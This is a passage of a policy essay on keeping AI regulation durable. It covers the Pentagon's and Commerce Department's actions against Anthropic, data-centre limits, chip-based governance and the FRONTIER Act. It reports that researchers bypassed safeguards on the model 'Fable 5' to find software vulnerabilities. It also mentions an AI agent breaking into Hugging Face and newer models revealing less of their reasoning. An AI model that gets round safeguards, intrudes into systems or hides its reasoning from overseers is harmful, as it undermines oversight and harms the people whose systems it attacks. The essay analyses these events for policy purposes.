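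Investors and many Nvidia employees also wanted Huang back, so Trump's pressure may not have been decisive. Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, Nvidia's board had an undisputed right to choose the chief executive but could not make its choice last. The episode is more worrying for export policy, because the government that had to judge whether Nvidia's leadership was a security risk also wanted a particular answer for economic reasons. Democratic senators have promised to investigate why the president intervened.

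### Electricity and land

Governments that cannot stop the sale of chips may still be able to stop the data centres that use them. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, and in November voters elsewhere backed dozens of local measures against them.

Texas matters because developers had planned so much there. By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand to the state's main grid, mostly for data centres, compared with the grid's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. But many of the requests were speculative or duplicated requests elsewhere, so a pause could remove many of them without stopping much real construction. A pause also does not affect data centres that already have power.

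Singapore tried something similar between 2019 and 2022, when it stopped approving most new data centres because of their demand for electricity and land. Much of the construction moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia. When Singapore began approving projects again, it required high energy efficiency. The pause changed where companies built and how much power they wasted, but the government did not use it to influence what they ran in the data centres.

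A developer can also supply its own power. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI brought in dozens of gas turbines to run its Colossus data centre. The turbines drew protests over air pollution, but they let xAI start training before the local grid could fully supply the site.

Restrictions on electricity and land mostly affect where companies develop AI and how quickly they can expand. A county can set conditions on noise, water use or backup generators because these concern the building's effects on its surroundings. If the county required the building's tenant to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, the owner could argue that the county had exceeded its authority. The county would also have no way to tell which of a model's abilities came from computing done in that building.

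A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency, and lets the grid operator order them to do so. This gives the operator fast and powerful physical control over electricity use, but it is meant for power shortages. A legislature could in principle link it to a safety rule, though the penalty would be crude because one data centre may serve many companies.

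Local opposition could still affect how developers behave if it spread widely enough to make computing capacity scarce everywhere. Slower growth in capacity would give regulators more time to learn and make cloud providers more willing to drop a developer that broke a rule, as in the earlier example of joint punishment.

Scarcity could also do harm. A developer with too little capacity has to choose between safety tests and work that brings in money. It might build in a country with weaker rules, although large investments there would expose it to the obsolescing bargain. Voters mainly worried about electricity bills may stop resisting if a company offers to pay for its own power plants.

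### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also pressure a developer as its customer. The Department of War had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

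Officials then took several steps against the company. The table also includes the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which came from a separate dispute.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth | Announcements on social media | Formal measures followed within days |
| By early March | Hegseth | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A California court blocked the measure in March and set it aside in August |
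| 3 March | Hegseth | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | An appeals court in Washington upheld the measure in September |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Export regulations | The department lifted the order on 30 June |

Both procurement laws let the department exclude a supplier that creates a "supply chain risk". At first, the measures went far beyond the department's own purchases. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes them as permanently stopping all federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and banning defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which provide much of Anthropic's computing capacity, are defence contractors, so the ban, read literally, could have cut Anthropic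 off from them.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). The California court blocked one of them on 26 March, and in its final ruling in August it called the government's evidence "slim". National Law Review explains that § 3252 covers the risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract did not fit that description. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements about how AI should be used.

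The appeals court for the District of Columbia was much more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the department.

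The supply chain security law applies if "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. It accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they did not dispute the California ruling, because it concerned a narrower law.

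This reasoning could apply to any developer, since every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and might send updates. It also relied on past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. A limit that a developer adds for safety can therefore become the legal ground for excluding it from defence work.

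The surviving designation has a much smaller practical effect than the original ban. It lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government or from selling to those contractors for other purposes. However, the law firm observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risks for companies that use Claude in government work.

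The ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

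Losing the contract did not make Anthropic drop its limits. The contract's full value was only slightly more than the company earned in one day in the third quarter of 2026. The department claimed to have replaced most of Anthropic's work within months. Each side could manage without the other, so neither had much power to force a change through the contract alone. A developer that earned half its revenue from defence would have found it far harder to keep its limits.

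The original ban on business with defence contractors was more dangerous because it also threatened Anthropic's suppliers and customers. If it had remained in force, Amazon and Google might have had to choose between their military contracts and a company in which they had invested billions. The California court protected Anthropic from part of that pressure by enforcing legal limits on the government, which helped the company keep its safety restrictions.

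### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department's June order had a much quicker effect. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter that barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company disagreed with the order but complied.

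The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that the flaw could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when the government first asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique revealed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find.

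Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including two from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the findings are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of little they could not get elsewhere.

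As a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, Amazon had reasons not to punish the company. Amazon's researchers found the flaw, and the government learned of it and took the action that hurt Anthropic, without Amazon having to suspend a contract. It is unclear whether anyone at Amazon wanted that outcome, but a supplier that would never cut off a large customer may still be willing to report a problem.

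The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can require a single company to get a licence immediately, without a public rule. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and he considers the department's legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful about that authority.

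The regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners and did not identify any military intelligence use. Harvard Law Review also questions whether typing a request into a model counts as exporting the model. Users receive answers but never see the model's code or weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which Anthropic itself has warned about. However, the regulations generally do not treat the mere possibility of access as an export.

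Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so Anthropic got its models back without a court ruling on whether the order was lawful. By comparison, nearly seven months passed between the Pentagon's designation in March and the appeals court's decision. A government can use a quick order to extract concessions before a judge rules on it, even if the order's legal basis is weak. This hurts a developer most when its newest model brings in much of its revenue and will soon be out of date.

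To end the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also rejects harmless requests for help with code more often than before. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, share information about serious misuse, and provide computing capacity for government research. The commerce secretary lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to a set of conditions, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. The government changed the developer's behaviour in under three weeks, which no American safety statute had clearly done.

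Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the White House had created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release and ruled out mandatory licences. The letter then imposed a licence requirement on one company. Developers have little idea how to avoid a rule that officials can create overnight, and they must rely on the same officials to apply it fairly.

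There is some evidence that the Commerce Department's order was meant to punish Anthropic. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a broader worry that officials could use export controls and model reviews to discipline companies that defy them. But the Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened the filter, while the Pentagon went on defending its own ban. If the department had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, it would have had little reason to lift the order so soon.

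Within four months, one part of the American government had punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models, and another had suspended its models because it considered their restrictions too weak. Campaigners who want governments to be able to quickly stop a dangerous model should therefore expect officials to use the same power against a developer that refuses a dangerous request. Two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted governments to be able to block models found unacceptably risky in such tests, with protections against political favouritism. The order to Anthropic cited no independent assessment and set no standard that its models could meet.

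## Designing a constraint that can last

The Commerce Department made Anthropic strengthen its safeguards in under three weeks, but it created no rule that would bind the next developer. Legislators who want a more durable rule can fit it to the existing balance of power, so that no strong party has much reason to fight it. Or they can change the balance by giving the rule's defenders money, information or legal rights, so that a stricter rule can hold. Khan's preference for modest rules favours fitting rules to the balance, while Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives more reason to change it.

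### Rules that leading companies prefer to uncertainty

A company may support a rule it dislikes because it fears a worse one. Suppose a developer thinks that, if no law passes this year, there is a one-in-four chance that a later law will cost it $200 million a year. If a moderate law now would prevent the harsher one, the developer should accept one that costs less than $50 million a year. If an election raises the chance of the harsher law to one in two, it should accept a cost of up to $100 million a year. The terms a developer will agree to therefore depend on what legislators could plausibly do without its agreement.

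The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a success of this kind. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed limits for years. It changed its position in 1986, when the American government seemed likely to impose limits on its own, because a treaty would also bind foreign competitors. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes. Governments first agreed to halve production of the main chemicals and three years later agreed to end it. AI developers have less reason to welcome tighter limits, because none of them has an obviously safer product to sell in place of a frontier model.

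Disclosure and audits may be acceptable to both large AI developers and safety advocates. Sam Liccardo, a congressman from Silicon Valley, sees support for them in both groups, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In return, the industry most wants a single set of national rules. Its lobby CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue that the lobby's own economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is better evidence of the industry's priorities than of the savings.

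A rule that leading companies like may protect them from competition. If compliance costs $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a challenger with $100 million spends 30%. Exempting small companies reduces this problem, though a company that outgrows the exemption faces a sudden extra cost.

The rule may also require only what companies already do, which is still useful if it stops them from doing less later. A law requiring Anthropic to keep its 2023 pledge would have constrained the company little at first but a good deal by February 2026, when it dropped the pledge.

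### Giving a rule's defenders more power

A regulator needs expertise and money that the industry cannot take away. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992, which let it hire many more reviewers. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry before each renewal. A permanent fee would give companies fewer chances to bargain.

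Even secure funding does not protect a regulator from its own leaders. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that legislators could not cut off its money through the annual budget. In February 2025 a new acting director told the staff to stop most work and declined to request the next payment. Later that year, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

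Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes, and compulsory insurance puts an insurer's money at risk too. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to check the boilers it insured, because explosions cost it money. An insurer of AI developers would have a similar reason to look for faults, and could charge careless developers more. But insurers avoid the largest risks. In 1957 American insurers would offer nuclear plants only $60 million of cover. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. If legislators did the same for AI, developers would have much less reason to worry about the worst accidents.

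A regulator normally has to take action to stop a company, but if a licence lapses unless the government renews it, the company has to keep asking for permission to continue. The East India Company's charter came up for renewal every 20 years. Parliament used the 1813 renewal to end most of the Company's trading monopoly in India, and the 1833 renewal to end its commercial business. A yearly licence would have restored the leverage that the attorneys general lost when they approved OpenAI's restructuring. However, a regulator that is afraid to shut down a service hospitals use will renew the licence whatever the company does. It could refuse more easily if each new model needed its own licence and older models stayed available.

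Fines tied to revenue grow with the company, but as the durability calculation showed, they do little if inspection falls behind. A fee on the computing power developers use for training could pay for more inspectors as the amount to inspect grows.

Legislators can also let people outside the government enforce a rule. The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets citizens sue companies that pollute more than their permits allow. When the Environmental Protection Agency cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, environmental groups filed many more of these suits. They could often prove violations with the discharge reports that the law required polluters to file.

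This would be harder to copy for catastrophic AI risks. American federal courts generally hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or are about to, so a group worried about a future disaster might not qualify. A company whose systems an AI agent had broken into, as happened to Hugging Face, would qualify much more easily.

### Why some reforms gain defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what happens to reforms after the publicity ends, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that the groups that lost can keep working to undo a law after it passes. A reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangements its opponents relied on and leads people to make investments that would lose value if the old system returned.

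Congress voted to deregulate airlines in 1978, and the agency that had controlled fares and routes closed at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, and new low-cost companies entered the market. Several airlines went bankrupt and some politicians wanted the old controls back, but the industry no longer had a shared interest in restoring them.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did neither to the same extent. It cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for this by removing many special deductions. The benefits were spread thinly, and few businesses reorganised themselves around a simpler tax code. The congressional committees that handed out tax breaks kept their powers, and lobbyists kept asking for more breaks. Within seven years the top rate had risen to 39.6%, and Congress continued to add exceptions.

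Patashnik's explanation is plausible, but it comes from a small number of cases whose outcomes he already knew. Deregulation is also easier to sustain than a safety law, because reviving a closed agency takes new legislation, while a safety regulator has to win its budget and bring cases every year.

His argument still gives legislators a reason to have a law's main duties take effect early. A developer that has paid for testing laboratories has some reason to want its rivals to pay too, and auditors with contracts will lobby to keep them. Illinois's law will have few such defenders before its audit requirement begins in 2028. However, auditors may mainly defend their fees and accept audits that find nothing.

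### Chips that need several governments' approval

Another way to change the balance is to build the rule into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could prove facts about the chip's work without revealing the model, for instance that a developer trained it with less than a certain amount of computing. It could also block work that broke a rule.

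In the most ambitious version, a large training run could start only if several governments approved it. The chips would stop working unless they regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months, and the main governments would have to sign any change to the rules. If someone forced a chip's case open, the chip would erase the secret keys that authenticate its reports, and could disable itself permanently.

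Outsiders would then no longer need to punish a developer for an unapproved training run, because the chips would not carry it out. But governments would first have to agree to the system, and none would rely on a chip if it suspected a rival had hidden a weakness in the design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore calls for an international body to settle the design, watch the factories and keep a register of powerful chips. Governments would also have to decide whose approval a training run needs and what to do about the ordinary chips already in data centres. The United States could start alone by requiring the hardware in chips it exports, but other countries would be accepting American control without sharing in it.

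Inspection would be difficult even with an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, which they calculate would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same arithmetic, the chance of exposing a single compromised device would be only 0.1%, and they think one might be enough to steal a powerful model. They propose several other layers of protection partly for this reason.

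Countries that can make chips could also leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones again. Petrie and colleagues think governments would stay in the agreement if three conditions held. Others would have to detect cheating early enough that the cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning a race for dominance. Governments would have to see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in uncoordinated development. They would also have to value winning no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

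A simple calculation shows how these numbers interact. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a government, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the government is almost indifferent between cheating and staying in the agreement. If it valued winning at 2, cheating would be worth 1.35 and it would leave. The hardware would help mainly by making a breach slower and easier to see, which limits how far power can shift before others respond. Petrie and colleagues expect secure versions to take several years to develop, so the hardware cannot replace laws that legislators could pass now.

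### Five questions about the FRONTIER Act

Legislators can estimate how long a rule is likely to hold by asking five questions:

1. Who gains from a breach?
2. Who would notice it?
3. Who can punish it, and at what cost to themselves?
4. Does their leverage grow with the company's?
5. Who would defend the law after a change of government?

The FRONTIER Act is a good test because its two versions follow different strategies. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers, and larger companies must also meet the duties of the tiers below them.

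| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register every year |
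| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer would gain most from a breach when obeying meant delaying or withdrawing a model. The maximum fine for most breaches is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. In the earlier example of a model that raised revenue by a tenth, each day of delay cost Anthropic about $9 million and OpenAI about $5 million. Either company could therefore profit from releasing the model before finishing the assessments its framework promised, unless a court stopped it with an injunction, which the bill lets prosecutors request.

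The July text is strongest on detecting breaches. A very large developer must give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models it uses only internally. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes first. Voluntary agreements with embedded evaluators offer some similar access, but a company can let them expire. The July text also counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify than under California's law.

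The bill still has gaps. The developer chooses and pays its verifier, and people harmed by an AI disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This is partly offset by the verifier's risk of losing its licence if it misses a serious weakness. The verifier would also have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and competent experts could easily disagree about that. The bill does not protect employees who report a breach. Inspection may also get harder, since AP reports that newer models do more work on their own while revealing less of their reasoning.

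The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in can punish a breach. Private citizens get no right to sue developers. A lawsuit would cost a state relatively little, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November, including Texas and Ohio, so there may be more officials willing to sue. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations blocks or suspends the state's case, so a federal government friendly to the industry might sue and settle cheaply before a state could win.

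The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. An order can apply to particular users or uses, which makes it easier for the government to issue, because hospitals could keep a service while other customers lost it. Breaking an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

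These orders would follow a more formal process than the letter that shut down Claude Fable 5. The secretary would have to explain the basis for an order, tell Congress within three days and state what would end the order. The government could not use other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still use those laws by giving a different reason, such as military intelligence. Until a final order replaced the first 45-day order, courts could review the first one only on constitutional grounds.

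Most of the enforcers' leverage would not grow as a company's own leverage grows. A year of daily $1 million fines would total $365 million, about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Developers' fees cover only the cost of registering them. An earlier draft of the wider legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates models, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at the same rate. Injunctions and prison sentences keep their force as a company grows, but prosecutors have to be willing to seek them. The yearly registration gives the government little extra leverage, because the bill provides no grounds for refusing a company that files the form accurately and pays.

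The July text is weakest after a change of government. Most of the law would then depend on an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary. This official could raise the size thresholds but not lower them. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department licenses the first one, so the official could keep it from ever starting by licensing nobody. States could sue under the federal law but could not fill its gaps with their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for developers. This ban on state rules has no expiry date, whereas the June draft limited its ban to three years, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

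Trahan's revision would preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but not the full text, and Obernolte had not accepted the changes. None of the reported changes would make the fines increase with the size of the company.

Allowing stricter state laws would matter most if a later federal government stopped enforcing its own. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze, so the states would probably defend their powers. But the federal government can pressure them one at a time. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how a Republican safety bill in Utah died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia,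 then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one, which suggests that defying the White House on AI did not end his political career.

The July version fits the existing balance of power, since companies would accept audits in return for a single set of rules. The November version tries to change that balance by keeping the states as a second set of enforcers. It would probably last longer but may be less likely to pass, because it removes much of what the industry would have gained and Democrats still need some Republican votes in the Senate. A compromise could override state laws only while the federal system works. For example, state laws would automatically apply again if the Commerce Department had not licensed any verifiers by a fixed date. Companies would then have a reason to want the federal law enforced.

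### Whether designing around power gives up on legitimacy

A law designed around a company's strength can look illegitimate. In a democracy, elected representatives are supposed to decide what companies owe to others. If they ask only what companies will tolerate, a company can get a more favorable law by making itself harder to govern. Compliance may suffer too. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found from interviews in Chicago that belief in the authorities' legitimacy influenced people's obedience more than fear of punishment did. He studied individuals, but a company's engineers and managers may think similarly.

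An unenforced rule protects nobody, however legitimate it is, but it can become useful later. Jackson Giles had a right to vote under the Fifteenth Amendment, and in 1903 the Supreme Court would not help him use it. Congress relied on that amendment when it passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and the Court upheld the main parts of the Act on the same basis the following year. This is a good reason to keep an ambitious rule in the statute book, although the Act came 62 years after the Court turned Giles away.

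The objection is stronger against fitting a rule to the balance of power than against changing the balance. Legislators who drop an audit requirement because developers dislike it let developers help decide how safe the public should be. If they keep it and fund inspectors to enforce it, they consider the companies' power only in choosing how to reach a publicly chosen goal. Khan recognised that legitimacy also adds to holding power, because people are more willing to make sacrifices for a cause they think is right. In a 2026 survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Legislators who weaken a bill to satisfy developers may therefore lose some of the public support they need to enforce it.
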